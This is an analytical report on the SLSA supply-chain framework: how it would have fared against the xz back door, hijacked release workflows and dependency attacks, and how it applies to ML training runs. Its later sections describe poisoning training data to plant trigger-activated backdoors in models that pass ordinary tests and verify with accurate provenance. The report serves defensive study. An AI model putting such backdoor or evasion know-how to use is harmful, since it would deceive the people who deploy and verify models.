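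The attacker first changed three lines of the release workflow so that any push to main would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote it to publish without anyone's involvement. Version 0.2.20 could not be installed, but version 0.2.21 worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Its single malicious line, in a 99-kilobyte file, ran when a user started the program and ultimately gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

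The provenance of 0.2.21 is still in a public log and correctly records the attacker's commit. It would have passed a check of the repository and the builder, and also of the workflow if the attacker kept the workflow's filename. GitHub's signed record also includes the type of event that started the build. A verifier that compared the event type with those of earlier releases might have detected the new trigger, but SLSA does not require that comparison. CloudSEK recommends an alert for any change to a release workflow's trigger, which would have gone off 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

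Source L4 would have required a second person to approve the three-line change. At Source L3, the project would have needed its own rule covering workflow files.

### What two-party review cannot stop

Each of the three attackers used one stolen account, the situation that two-party review handles best. Review is much weaker against people who are authorized to approve changes. According to its documentation, SLSA does not address two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a reviewer who reads carefully but misses a disguised flaw. Adding reviewers would make all of these less likely, with diminishing returns. A malicious producer can appoint two complicit reviewers.

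One person with two accounts can also pass as two people. Producers following SLSA are supposed to ensure that nobody controls more than one account with review rights, but this is difficult for an open-source project whose contributors have never met.

A project with one maintainer cannot meet Source L4, because outsiders can comment on a change but only trusted persons can approve it. The maintainer could make someone else a trusted person, as the maintainer of xz did, but would then be trusting the newcomer with the whole project.

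### The xz back door

xz is a compression library that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone when an account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Over the next two years, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Many people now suspect that the same group ran all of them. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and took over the releases.

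Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, released in February and March 2024, contained a back door. On some Linux distributions, it would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands through the SSH login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were unusually slow, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024.

The back door had two parts. Its compiled code was in the public repository, inside binary files that looked like test data for the compression library, including one made to look like a deliberately corrupted archive. The script that started the extraction, a modified copy of build-to-host.m4, was only in the release archives. When someone built xz from a release archive, the script extracted the hidden code and the build linked it into the library. Builds from the repository lacked the script, so the test files had no effect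 on them.

Because of xz's build system, its release archives normally contain generated scripts that are absent from the repository, so one more drew no attention. In many other projects, a mismatch between archive and repository would look suspicious.

The script is a case of threat F, since the published archive didn't reflect the official source. If xz had built its archives on a hosted platform that met Build L2, and the Linux distributions had required the provenance, an archive that Jia Tan had altered by hand would have failed the digest check. To get the script into a release, Jia Tan would have had to commit it or change the official build steps, and either change would have been visible in the repository.

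The test files fall under threat B, or under threat A if a co-maintainer who controls releases counts as the producer. No build level would have affected them. Source L4 would have required Collin's approval, but nobody can read a compressed file byte by byte. SLSA's remedy for unreadable changes is to show the reviewer a rendered version, which works for a photograph but helps little with an archive that is supposed to be corrupt. Collin could have asked for a program that generated the test files, and a refusal might have raised suspicion. But after two years of useful contributions from Jia Tan, he might have approved the files without asking.

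So SLSA could have blocked the route the attackers used. Their remaining route would have been worse for them because the entire back door would have been public. No one can know whether anyone would have noticed it there before Freund did.

### Does provenance give false assurance?

These attacks have led to complaints that provenance makes people feel safer than they are. In SC Media, Brad LaPorte of the security vendor Morphisec argues that after earlier Shai-Hulud waves, the standard advice was to scan dependencies and demand attestations. He says developers then began to treat an attestation as evidence that code was harmless, when it only shows where the code came from. His company has an interest in this argument, since he also recommends runtime controls, but the cases support him. CloudSEK notes that the malicious dforge-mcp release would have passed "npm audit signatures", the command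 a careful user would run to check it.

According to SLSA, provenance forces malicious behaviour into public source code, where others can find it. There is good evidence that this helps investigators. Cycode used public commit and registry records to reconstruct the keyv attack to the minute, and anyone can still look up the commit behind the dforge-mcp release. The malicious file in Codecov's storage bucket had no record linking it to a commit.

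The reply is less convincing as a promise of protection, because a public commit protects users only if someone reads it in time. The attackers made that difficult in @asyncapi/specs by putting about 700 spaces before the malicious code to push it off a reviewer's screen. Eleven days after the dforge-mcp release, CloudSEK had still found no advisory about it in OSV or GitHub's database.

Tracing a release to a commit also doesn't identify the attacker. The AsyncAPI commits listed their author as "Your Name", with an example.com address, and the credential belonged to a bot. The records can be deleted too. Datadog Security Labs found that the attacker deleted the record of a workflow run, and AsyncAPI asked GitHub to help purge the malicious commits so that nobody would download them by accident. Purging them is a sensible precaution, but it removes evidence, because the provenance refers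 to those commits. Source L2 allows a project to erase history only for legal or privacy reasons, so a project at that level would have to keep the malicious commit and undo it with a new one.

Users can get more out of the public record by waiting before they install a new release. Waiting one day would have been enough to avoid the malicious AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp versions, but not the xz back door, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, and it only works if other people examine the release in the meantime.

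## Why a build level says nothing about dependencies

Most software depends on packages that other people wrote, and a build level covers none of them. In SLSA's threat model, an attack on one artifact is also a dependency threat to anything built with it. If application A includes library B, and B's build uses tool C, then an attack on C's source code or build is a dependency threat to both A and B. It reaches A only if someone builds B with the compromised C and then builds A with the resulting B.

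### Libraries, tools and runtime dependencies

An artifact is a build dependency if it is present in the build environment and can influence the output. The simplest example is a bundled library. If MyPackage copies libDep's compiled code into its own program, any flaw in libDep becomes a flaw in MyPackage. This can happen without an attack. In SLSA's example, a contributor accidentally introduces a vulnerability into libDep, and the next build of MyPackage includes it.

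Build tools are harder to track because the finished product contains no copy of them. Suppose MyPackage's build uses the standard program tar to pack its archive, and an attacker has altered tar so that it inserts a back door into every executable it packs. SLSA's remedy is for the build platform to verify its disk image, or the individual tools on it, before the build starts. This works if the attacker altered tar after tar was built, because the altered program's digest no longer matches tar's provenance. But if the attacker got malicious code into tar's official source, the digest matches and the check passes, so SLSA calls the remedy partial. Its draft build environment track would require provenance for build images.

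A runtime dependency is a package that has to be on the user's machine when MyPackage runs. It can become a build dependency by accident, typically because MyPackage's tests load it during the build. A compromised copy of the dependency could then alter MyPackage's archive while the tests run. Maintainers can prevent this by running tests in a separate environment that cannot write to the finished archive.

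SLSA excludes a runtime dependency from MyPackage's dependency threats if the build never loads it, and treats it as a separate artifact with its own threats A to I. This distinction makes sense for grading builds, but it matters little to a user whose installer fetches both packages with one command. Even a perfect check of everything that went into MyPackage's build would miss a malicious runtime dependency, so the installer has to verify that package separately.

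### The argument for independent levels

SLSA could have defined Build L3 so that a package qualified only if its dependencies did too. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* gives the reasons for not doing so:

1. If a level required every dependency to have the same level, work would have to start at the very beginning of the supply chain and move forward.
2. Projects would then have to secure the least risky components first, and everyone further downstream would be stuck until they finished.
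3. With independent levels, all projects can improve at the same time and start where the risk is greatest.

The claim about starting at the beginning is correct for the strict rule it describes. It may even understate the problem, since a compiler is the output of an older compiler, and the chain goes back to software that predates provenance. But SLSA doesn't address weaker rules. A level could require only that dependencies reach L1, for example, or set requirements only for direct dependencies. The greater obstacle is that any such rule needs a complete list of dependencies, which no build level requires.

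SLSA offers no evidence that the earliest components are the least risky, and this claim is the weakest part of its argument. xz was far upstream of most of the software that relied on it, which made it such a good target. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim. Under a strict rule, one small library without provenance would keep every package built with it at L0, however well the packages' maintainers had secured their own builds. Those builds would still be safer, but the maintainers could not show it, and some would probably not bother to secure them.

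Independent levels clearly allow parallel work. SLSA says this is a lesson from deploying other security controls throughout Google, but a single company can direct its teams in a way that nobody can direct open-source maintainers. It is less certain that people will then start with the greatest risk, because they would need to know what their software depends on, and the level gives them no reason to find out. Once MyPackage reaches L3, its maintainers gain no further credit on the build track for examining libDep.

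A more practical objection is that users will read "Build L3" as a grade for everything inside the package. SLSA's introduction makes this mistake easy, because it compares SLSA to food safety rules and says users will know that nothing unexpected was added to the product. The same introduction later says that dependencies are excluded, but someone who only sees a level beside a package name won't read either passage. Specialists can get it wrong too. The security vendor Xygeni credits v1.2 with "stronger rules for selecting, tracking and verifying dependencies", although the specification's list of changes contains no such rules and its threat chapter says that v1.2 does not explicitly address dependency threats.

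One vendor's mistake doesn't show how common the misreading is. If it is common, a strict transitive level would be a poor fix, because nearly every package would be at L0 and users would learn nothing from the level. Publishing information about dependencies next to the package's own level would be more useful.

### A Build L3 package with mixed dependencies

Suppose MyPackage is at Build L3 and its supply chain includes five other artifacts. A registry decides to apply SLSA recursively, which is an optional last step of verification in the specification.

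| Artifact | Role | Build level | Whose provenance lists it | Result of the recursive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libDep | A library inside MyPackage | L2 | MyPackage's | Accepted |
| libZip | A library inside libDep | L0 | libDep's | Stops, because libZip has no provenance |
| Compiler | Compiles MyPackage | L3 | MyPackage's | Accepted |
| Older compiler | Compiled the compiler | L0 | The compiler's | Stops, but the registry allows an exception |
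| testkit | A program that MyPackage's build downloads and runs | Unknown | Nobody's | Never checked |

MyPackage's level concerns only the link between this archive and good/my-package, which would be just as sound if libDep contained a back door.

To check libDep too, the registry reads the digests of libDep and the compiler from resolvedDependencies in MyPackage's provenance. It then verifies libDep in the same way as MyPackage, using the expected values for libDep. This new evidence shows that nobody replaced libDep after its build and that its provenance lists the official source. Since libDep is only at L2, another build on the same platform could still have tampered with it.

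The registry needs expectations for each dependency's package name, but an entry in resolvedDependencies doesn't have to include a version or an address. The entry may identify the exact bytes that went into the build without identifying the package they came from.

The check stops at libZip because libZip has no provenance to verify and no list of its own dependencies to follow. The registry therefore has to reject MyPackage or make an exception. According to SLSA, exceptions will almost always be necessary because any long enough chain reaches something at L0. SLSA's example is "the compiler's compiler's compiler's … compiler".

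The v1.0 specification suggested pinning dependencies that can't be verified, preferably by digest rather than version number. Pinning fixes the exact copy that a build uses. If libDep's maintainers pin libZip, an attacker can't swap in a different copy later, but pinning doesn't show that the first copy was safe.

### Dependencies missing from the list

testkit is a more serious problem than libZip because the registry doesn't know that it exists. Every check the registry can run has passed or ended in a known exception, and the result would look the same if testkit were malicious.

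Provenance can omit a dependency and still meet Build L3, because the dependency list is only best effort at that level. If a build script fetches foo.sh, and foo.sh fetches bar.tar.gz, SLSA recommends listing both but does not require it, and a platform may have no reliable way to observe the second download. A possible future Build L4 might require complete lists and prevent builds from using any dependency not listed.

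At Build L2, the tenant's build steps may generate the resolvedDependencies list instead of the platform, so an attacker who controls libDep's build could leave out an incriminating entry. L3 requires the control plane to generate or verify every field, but the wording keeps the exceptions allowed at L2, so it isn't clear whether L3 closes this loophole. Platforms are supposed to document any field that tenants generate.

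A verifier can't tell from the provenance whether its list of dependencies is complete. Version 0.2 of the provenance format had a field for this, but version 1.0 removed it, so verifiers now have to consult the builder's documentation. An empty list and a missing list also mean the same thing, so a build with no dependencies looks like one whose platform recorded none. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, advises recording dependency information as incomplete whenever the tool can't observe it reliably. It also warns against filling the gap with declared dependencies, since they may differ from what the build actually fetched.

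A software bill of materials might show libZip, which is in the finished product, but it would be less likely to show testkit, which ran during the build and left only its effects behind.

### Dependency levels in a verification summary

A registry can include the result of its recursive check in the verification summary attestation it issues for a package. The optional dependencyLevels field counts the package's transitive dependencies at each level. For MyPackage, the summary could list the archive at L3, with one dependency at L3, one at L2 and two at L0.

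The registry counts each dependency once per track, at the highest level it verified. It can also reuse an earlier summary for libDep if the digest matches, instead of retracing libDep's whole supply chain for every package that uses it. An empty dependencyLevels field means that the package has no dependencies, while a missing field means that the verifier makes no claim about them, a distinction that provenance doesn't make.

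These per-level counts are the closest thing in v1.2 to a transitive rating. They are better than a single number, which could hide the levels of all the other dependencies behind that of one old compiler. A company could refuse any package with more than two dependencies at L0. But the field doesn't name the dependencies, so the company can't tell whether one at L0 is an old compiler or a library that handles passwords. The counts also omit anything missing from resolvedDependencies, so MyPackage's total leaves out testkit and anything that went into libZip.

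Users can easily overlook the field because the required steps for checking a summary verify only the package's own level. Checking the levels of its dependencies is optional.

### Would recursion have stopped event-stream?

event-stream is a JavaScript library that SLSA uses as its known case of a dependency threat. According to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, the attacker added a harmless dependency to event-stream and later updated that dependency with malicious code. The update didn't match the code on GitHub, so the upload was itself a case of threat F. SLSA claims that applying SLSA recursively to all dependencies would have prevented this attack, because the provenance would have shown either an improper builder or source code from somewhere other than GitHub.

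The claim holds for the attack as it happened, but only with a strict verifier. The attack took place in 2018, five years before npm supported provenance. A verifier that made an exception for packages without provenance could have accepted the malicious update as an L0 package. SLSA expects verifiers to make such exceptions somewhere in almost every supply chain.

The verifier would also have had to find the dependency. People who installed event-stream normally received its dependencies as separate packages, which makes them runtime dependencies. A build that only packed event-stream's own files might not have fetched the malicious package, so its provenance might not have listed it. The check would have worked better on an application that bundled both packages, or in an installer that verified every package it fetched.

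Even then, the attacker, who controlled the dependency, could have committed the malicious code to its GitHub repository and released it through the usual workflow. The builder and the source would both have been as expected, so SLSA is right to say only that recursion would stop "this particular vector". However, the attacker would have had to publish the malicious code where others could read it, as happened with the test files in xz.

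Checking build levels recursively also misses attacks on the source code of an honest dependency. Suppose PHP had released a version with the two commits an intruder added on its server, and a company had built it into a container image. The PHP build and the image build could both have met L3, and a recursive check would have accepted them. The malicious release of @asyncapi/specs did reach users this way. It had valid provenance from the official repository, so it would have passed a provenance check whether it was checked directly or as a dependency.

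A verifier could also check source levels recursively. That might help against a stolen maintainer account if the project requires a second person's approval. A source level would have been weak evidence for PHP, because the intruder had broken into the server that should have enforced the rules.

Recursive checks are more useful against dependency confusion, which SLSA classes under threat H. The attacker registers a public package with the same name as a company's internal one and waits for a badly configured build to fetch the public copy. If the company builds its internal packages at L2 or above and checks each one against expectations before installing it, the attacker's copy fails the check. The check doesn't help if a developer mistypes a package name and gets a malicious package with a similar name, because the expectations are then for the wrong package.

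### The draft dependency track

SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft, says that recursive verification is "not achievable across most of the open-source ecosystem", because most projects don't publish the necessary attestations. Under the draft, an organisation instead records how each third-party dependency entered its own systems, which requires no action from the dependency's producer.

The organisation fetches dependencies through an ingestion platform, usually an internal package store with tools for checking and scanning files. The platform issues an attestation for each dependency. In SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, the simplest attestation gives the package's digest, original registry, name and version, and records when and how the package entered the platform. At higher levels, it also records the checks the platform performed and, for a transitive dependency, which direct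 dependency brought it in.

An organisation can have several reasons to trust a dependency. It may have verified the producer's own provenance, obtained the package from a source it already trusts, or put the package through its own security review. The draft accepts any of these and leaves later users to decide whether the recorded reasons are good enough. Its levels grade the record:

| Level | What it requires |
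|---|---|
| Dep L1, Inventoried | An attestation identifies each dependency that the platform admits, but it may be unsigned |
| Dep L2, Controlled | Builds are set up to fetch direct and transitive dependencies through the platform, which checks each file's integrity and any publisher's signature, records the policies it applied and signs the attestation |
| Dep L3, Screened | The platform is the only possible route, looks for attestations from the producer and records the outcome, and keeps its signing key and other dependencies' records out of reach of a malicious dependency |

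The L3 protections respond to the installation scripts of worms such as Shai-Hulud. The word "Screened" overstates what the level guarantees. The draft's summary table mentions lists of known malicious packages, malware feeds and a minimum age for new versions, but the detailed requirements make all of these optional. SLSA confirms in its description of current work that the track doesn't prescribe scans or lists of banned packages.

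Dep L3 would address the testkit problem. MyPackage's build could reach the network only through the ingestion platform, so its script could download testkit only if the platform had admitted it and recorded its digest. The maintainers could then refer to that record in MyPackage's resolvedDependencies. At Dep L2, the script could still bypass the platform.

The track would do less about libZip, because MyPackage's build fetches a prebuilt copy of libDep with libZip already inside it, so the ingestion platform never handles libZip as a separate file. The draft requires a release's attestations to be enough to list every transitive third-party dependency that contributed to it, but it doesn't explain how a platform should find libraries already compiled into a dependency. Rebuilding libDep from source would help, but the draft leaves that to a possible future addition.

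Dep L3 and Build L3 are also easy to confuse. A Dep L3 platform may admit a dependency that has no provenance, or whose provenance failed verification, as long as it records the absence or failure. An organisation that wants to keep such packages out has to set that rule itself.

The draft covers only third-party build dependencies. It leaves out runtime dependencies, developer tools and container base images, so it would not cover every dependency that can harm a user.

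*SLSA Dependency Track Update* (Kydyraliev and Diglio, 2025) reported progress on the track in June 2025 for a working group that includes Google and Microsoft. In November 2026 the track was still a draft that SLSA could change or discard, and a proposal to restructure it was open for community review. Some details remain unsettled, including the name of the field for the producer's attestations, which differs between SLSA's two draft documents. Until SLSA approves a version, organisations can experiment with these attestations but have no stable standard for claiming a Dep level.

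## How a model training run fits the build model

A machine learning model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers produced by a training job. The job runs the model on examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. Like a software build, the job reads input files, follows instructions and writes output files. In October 2023, Google's security team proposed applying SLSA to training and argued that doing so needs no special extensions for machine learning.

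Suppose a company trains a model called MyModel. The training code is in the repository good/my-model, with its settings in train.yaml. The company starts from a base checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier model's weights) that another organisation published, and continues training it on 10,000 files of web text, called shards. The job runs on a GPU cluster, inside a container image that includes the training framework PyTorch. It saves a new checkpoint every few hours, and the company releases the last one as MyModel.

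### The parts of a training run

| Part | Place in the build model | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The repository's address is an external parameter and the commit is a dependency. In SLSA's wider supply-chain model, the code is source | Very little |
| Settings and random seed | External parameters if the tenant passes them at the start, or part of the commit if they are in train.yaml | Where to record a setting that changes during the run |
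| Data shards | Dependencies | Whether they are source in the wider model |
| Base checkpoint | Dependency | How to check it if its publisher provides no provenance |
| Framework and container image | Dependencies | Where the GPU driver belongs, since it usually comes with the machine and not the image |
| GPU cluster | Build platform, including the people who run it | Whether it counts if another platform signs the provenance |
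| Final weights | Output | Which of the run's many checkpoints is the output |

L3 provenance must list the name of MyModel's dataset, because it is an external parameter, but may omit the dataset's shards, because they are dependencies. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), warns that a dataset's contents may change through cleaning, copying and extension without a new version number. The name can then match expectations even though the bytes have changed. The company could list every shard's digest in one file and pass that file's digest as an external parameter, but this helps only if the training code checks each shard as it loads.

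The random seed sets the starting point for the job's random choices, such as the order of the examples. A second run with the same seed and inputs normally produces different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives several reasons: GPUs finish parallel work in a varying order, rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, and the framework may choose different routines. These differences grow over millions of steps. SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds, so the variation doesn't affect MyModel's level. But it rules out checking the weights against those from an independent run, the kind of check that could have exposed the SolarWinds implant.

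The provenance can easily fail to cover the GPU cluster. Suppose the company starts the training job from a workflow on an L3 platform that has no GPUs. The workflow sends the job to a rented cluster, waits for it to finish and downloads the weights. Since L3 lets a build send work to machines outside the platform's trust boundary, the platform could sign L3 provenance for weights that it only downloaded. Anyone with enough access to the rented cluster could have altered those weights. L3 therefore gives little assurance about the weights unless the cluster is part of the platform that the verifier trusts.

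Provenance also doesn't record why the company chose a particular checkpoint. People often base the choice on test results, and Cesarano and Monperrus want lineage records to include the choice. Changing a safety threshold can change which model a company releases even if the training inputs stay the same.

### Whether training data is source

The shards go into resolvedDependencies whether or not they are source. Whether they are source matters to a verifier who wants to trace them further back, because tracing stops at source but continues through dependencies. An artifact counts as source only if it is what people wrote or reviewed, "without modification".

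The base checkpoint is the easier case. An earlier training run computed its weights, and nobody could review them by reading them. The checkpoint is therefore a dependency, and a verifier should ask for that run's provenance.

The shards are harder to classify because people wrote many of the web pages in them, but a program then removed the formatting, dropped duplicates and packed the text into files. Nobody has reviewed the result. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 5,700 years to read a dataset of 750 billion words. Chaudhuri and colleagues say it could be expensive or infeasible for people to review data with high confidence after every transformation.

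If the company classifies the data as source anyway, an attacker who wrote one of the web pages becomes an author of MyModel's source. The verifier stops at the shards and checks only how the company accepts changes to them. That process could be graded on the source track. For example, the company could keep the list of shard digests in good/my-model and have two trusted persons approve every change to the list. This might formally satisfy Source L4, but the reviewers would be approving 10,000 hashes and would know even less about the contents than a reviewer of xz's binary test files would have known.

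If the data is a dependency, the dataset is a package with its own build. The programs that collected, filtered and split the text can each have provenance. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend storing each transformed dataset separately, with a provenance document that links to the original data. A verifier could then detect a shard replaced between filtering and training. Many of these steps are deterministic, so another party with the same raw data could repeat them and compare digests.

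The data still traces back to web pages that strangers wrote and that have no provenance. Calling the data a dependency also means that MyModel's build level doesn't cover it, so MyModel could reach L3 with a dataset at L0, or with shards that its provenance doesn't list. This rule, which in ordinary software excludes code that other people wrote, excludes much of what determines a model's behaviour.

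Web data is still better classed as a "dependency". That fits SLSA's definition, and tracing doesn't stop at files that nobody has read. Google's 2023 proposal uses the term, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes training data as roughly a subset of the dependencies. But the Google white paper lists datasets, model code and the training framework together as "sources" and "dependencies" and doesn't specify which is which.

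Datasets in the same training run can fall into different categories. If the company's staff write 2,000 example conversations, review each one and keep them in the repository, those conversations fully qualify as source. A continuously updated database, such as a search log, doesn't fit either category well, because an artifact has to be immutable. The company would have to save a fixed copy and train on that.

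SLSA's draft dependency track might suit web data better than recursive verification does, because the people who wrote the pages wouldn't have to do anything. But the track covers only third-party dependencies, so it's unclear how it would treat text that the company itself collected from the web.

### What Build L3 would establish

Suppose the company trains MyModel on a GPU cluster that meets L3, and the provenance matches expectations. A verifier then has good evidence that the job ran the recorded commit of good/my-model with the recorded parameters on that cluster. Other users of the cluster could not have interfered without a difficult attack, and nobody has replaced the weights since the job finished.

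Interference during training is a realistic threat. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite news reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. L3 isolation could help against an intern who attacked the job as another user of the cluster, but not against one who had administrator rights or could change the official training code.

Isolation on a training cluster has to cover shared storage. If every researcher can edit the folder that holds MyModel's dataset shards, another job could change a shard just before the training code reads it, and the provenance would still list the right dataset name. To prevent this, the platform could give the job a read-only copy of its inputs and a private place to save its checkpoints.

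According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, platforms find the higher levels hard to reach for models because training is long and expensive, often spans several systems, and needs specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate with the usual methods. Outside Google, they write, someone also has to build reusable training services that support GPUs or similar chips and keep provenance out of the tenant's control.

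### Access to a running job

A developer who finds a mistake in a software build can usually run the build again. A large training run is too expensive for that, so engineers have a strong reason to repair it while it runs. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, many training libraries let people "sideload" new data or code into a running job, and training often includes improvised steps that no central configuration records. Their April 2024 paper doesn't measure how common these practices are, and they may have changed since.

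L3 allows outside influence on a build only if the build itself requested it. The platform also must not offer any service that allows remote influence unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter.

Suppose MyModel's job stalls in its second week and an engineer logs in to a machine to fix it. As in a software build, the provenance would have to include everything the engineer did, and those commands would not match expectations. A strict verifier would reject MyModel, and a more lenient one would need someone to read and judge the commands. A platform can avoid this by removing the login and instead sending out logs and measurements, which people can read without influencing the run.

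Changes to settings are more ambiguous. An engineer may want to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, after the model's errors suddenly increase. If the engineer uses the platform's control panel, the provenance must list the change. But suppose the training code downloads a settings file from a server every 1,000 steps, and the engineer edits that file. On this reading of L3, the provenance may omit the change, because the job itself requested the influence and the file looks like a fetched dependency, which need not be listed.

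Some training methods need outside influence throughout the run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the job adjusts the weights to favour the better-rated ones. A malicious rater could push the model towards harmful answers, so Chaudhuri and colleagues want provenance to cover this process too. A verifier could hardly have an expected value for each rating, but the company could save each batch of ratings as a dataset with its own digest before the job uses it.

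Hardware failures raise a different problem. When a machine breaks, the job normally resumes from its last checkpoint, but L3's isolation rules don't mention interrupted builds. The resumed job could fit the build model in several ways:

- **The same build continues.** This seems reasonable if the control plane restarts the job automatically and no other job can alter the checkpoint. SLSA already treats all the machines in a distributed build as one environment.
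- **The checkpoint is a build cache.** L3 would then require the same output whether or not the job used the checkpoint. Training can't normally meet this requirement, because even two uninterrupted runs produce different weights.
- **A new build starts, with the checkpoint as a dependency.** This gives the clearest record, but each part of the run then has its own provenance. A verifier who reads only the last part learns little about the earlier ones.

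Starting a new build also works for debugging and for new settings. An engineer can stop the job, change the code or parameters through the official process, and restart from the last checkpoint. The company loses the work done since that checkpoint, which may be a few hours of expensive computing, but each change appears in provenance as a new commit or parameter. So L3 doesn't prevent engineers from intervening in a long run, but it favours ending one build and beginning another. The verifier then has to connect the builds' records using the checkpoint digests.

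### The case for extending SLSA to models

Google based its proposal on the similarity between attacks on software and attacks on models. Meiklejohn and colleagues made the comparison explicit in slides that adapt SLSA's threat diagram to models. The letters on the slides follow SLSA v1.0, so several differ from those in v1.2:

| Threat to a model | Letter on the slides | Closest threat in v1.2 |
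|---|---|---|
| Submitting an unauthorised change | A | B |
| Compromising the source repository | B | C |
| Training from modified source | C | D |
| Using a compromised dependency | D | Dependency, no letter |
| Compromising the training process | E | E |
| Uploading a modified model | F | F |
| Compromising the model hub | G | G |
| Using a compromised model | H | H |

The text of their paper reverses two of these, using D for the training process and E for dependencies.

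Their examples show that the comparison works well for the software around a model. Attackers have compromised PyTorch's own dependencies. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a model-sharing hub, that could have let an attacker upload files under someone else's name. Other attackers published models under names resembling those of reputable organisations. Similar attacks on npm and PyPI packages are well known.

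Meiklejohn and colleagues use SLSA's diagram but propose two measures other than build levels. Publishers would sign their models, which addresses threats F and G, and trainers would make cryptographic commitments to their datasets. A trainer could later use such a commitment to prove that the data did or didn't include a particular item. Neither measure would stop an attacker who interferes with a training job.

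Google's best argument for provenance is that nobody can reliably find tampering by inspecting the weights. Reverse engineering a program is slow but feasible, whereas testers can observe a model's behaviour on only a small fraction of possible inputs, so evidence of how the model was made is more valuable. If someone later finds a flaw in a training framework, a company can also search its provenance records for the models that need retraining. However, Google claims in its post that SLSA provenance includes "all build inputs", which no build level guarantees, so a search could miss a model whose provenance left out the framework.

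The proposal came with a small demonstration from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. *SLSA for Models* describes training models on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, using GitHub Actions or Google's cloud platform. In the GitHub version, the *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* workflow creates the provenance with an L3 generator, and users can check the result with SLSA's standard verifier.

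This shows that existing tools can handle a model as an ordinary build output, but it doesn't test the difficult parts, because the models are small enough to train without GPUs. In April 2025, the project still listed support for GPUs and for runs lasting several hours as future work. It had also postponed full support for models stored as a directory of files, partly because the provenance tool and the signing tool computed different hashes for them.

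### Objections to the build model

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast, and that any workable protection would add too much overhead. They reply that signing adds little overhead and that model hubs can add it without changing the training frameworks. This is a good defence of signing but not of Build L3, which requires changes to the training cluster.

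Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA only moves the problem from the model to whoever signs the record, because an attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a valid attestation. This is true, but SLSA guarantees no more than this for software. The objection matters more for models because a second training run can't serve as an exact check on the first.

They suggest verifying the deterministic steps, such as data preparation and file conversion, by repeating them, and using attestations only for the training step. This fits SLSA well if each step is a separate build. They are wrong that SLSA can represent only artifacts with a single parent. SLSA defines a build as a process that turns a set of input artifacts into a set of outputs, so the provenance of a model that combines two others can list both.

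A complete list of inputs would still omit important information about training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the datasets that a run was allowed to use from the batches it actually used. Two runs can have the same 10,000 shards, but one may read a shard 50 times while the other never opens it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) therefore propose that a trainer should attest the sampling policy, which decides how the job draws examples from each dataset, along with the random seed, the GPU type and a checksum of the training log. The proposal has no experimental results, but it identifies details that a verifier could use and that SLSA doesn't specifically require.

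The greatest limitation is that, even with a complete record, a reviewer can tell very little about what the model learned from the shards and the base checkpoint. Reviewing good/my-model shows how the training works, whereas reviewing MyPackage's commit can show much of what the package does. If an attacker has poisoned the data, an untampered L3 run can produce a harmful model with accurate provenance. The same is true of a software build with a malicious dependency, but every large model depends on inputs that nobody can fully review.

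### Adoption by 2026

In April 2024, Google was adopting the SLSA format for its own models. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the signed provenance links each model to the service account that trained it, so an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed. Google was also considering whether it could reconstruct the list of training data from its file access logs. This would avoid the need to isolate the whole training job, but it can be hard to match low-level log entries to particular models and datasets.

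In April 2025, Google released the first stable version of its model signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). The library's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, but such a compromise is the risk that SLSA build levels are meant to reduce. Google still described signed datasets and tamper-proof records of a model's history as future goals.

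Signing has since spread further than training provenance. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The signature lets users check that a model comes from NVIDIA, but it doesn't show which code or data produced the model. The paper also cites a draft by Sharif for attesting a model's history from its training data to its outputs. The draft is with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but anyone can submit a draft there.

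Tan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that developers rarely use cryptography to bind claims about training to the resulting model. If any developer has trained a large model at Build L3, it has not made this widely known.

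## Poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves in a chosen way. A common goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

A company worried about poisoning needs to know exactly which data the training job read and whether that data is harmful. Provenance that lists the data can show what the job read, but it cannot show whether the data is harmful, because a digest identifies a poisoned file just as precisely as a clean one.

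### A dataset of 1,000 shards

Suppose a company trains a model on a dataset of 1,000 shards, and the dataset's provider has published a signed list of the shards' digests. The training job runs on a Build L3 platform. Its provenance lists all 1,000 shards and their digests under resolvedDependencies, which is more than L3 requires.

An attacker could poison the data before the provider computes the digests, for example by publishing a web page that the provider then collects. The malicious text ends up in shard 417, and the provider signs that shard's digest. The provenance is accurate and every digest matches, so a verifier accepts the model. If someone later discovers the poison, the provenance can still help the company find every model trained on that shard.

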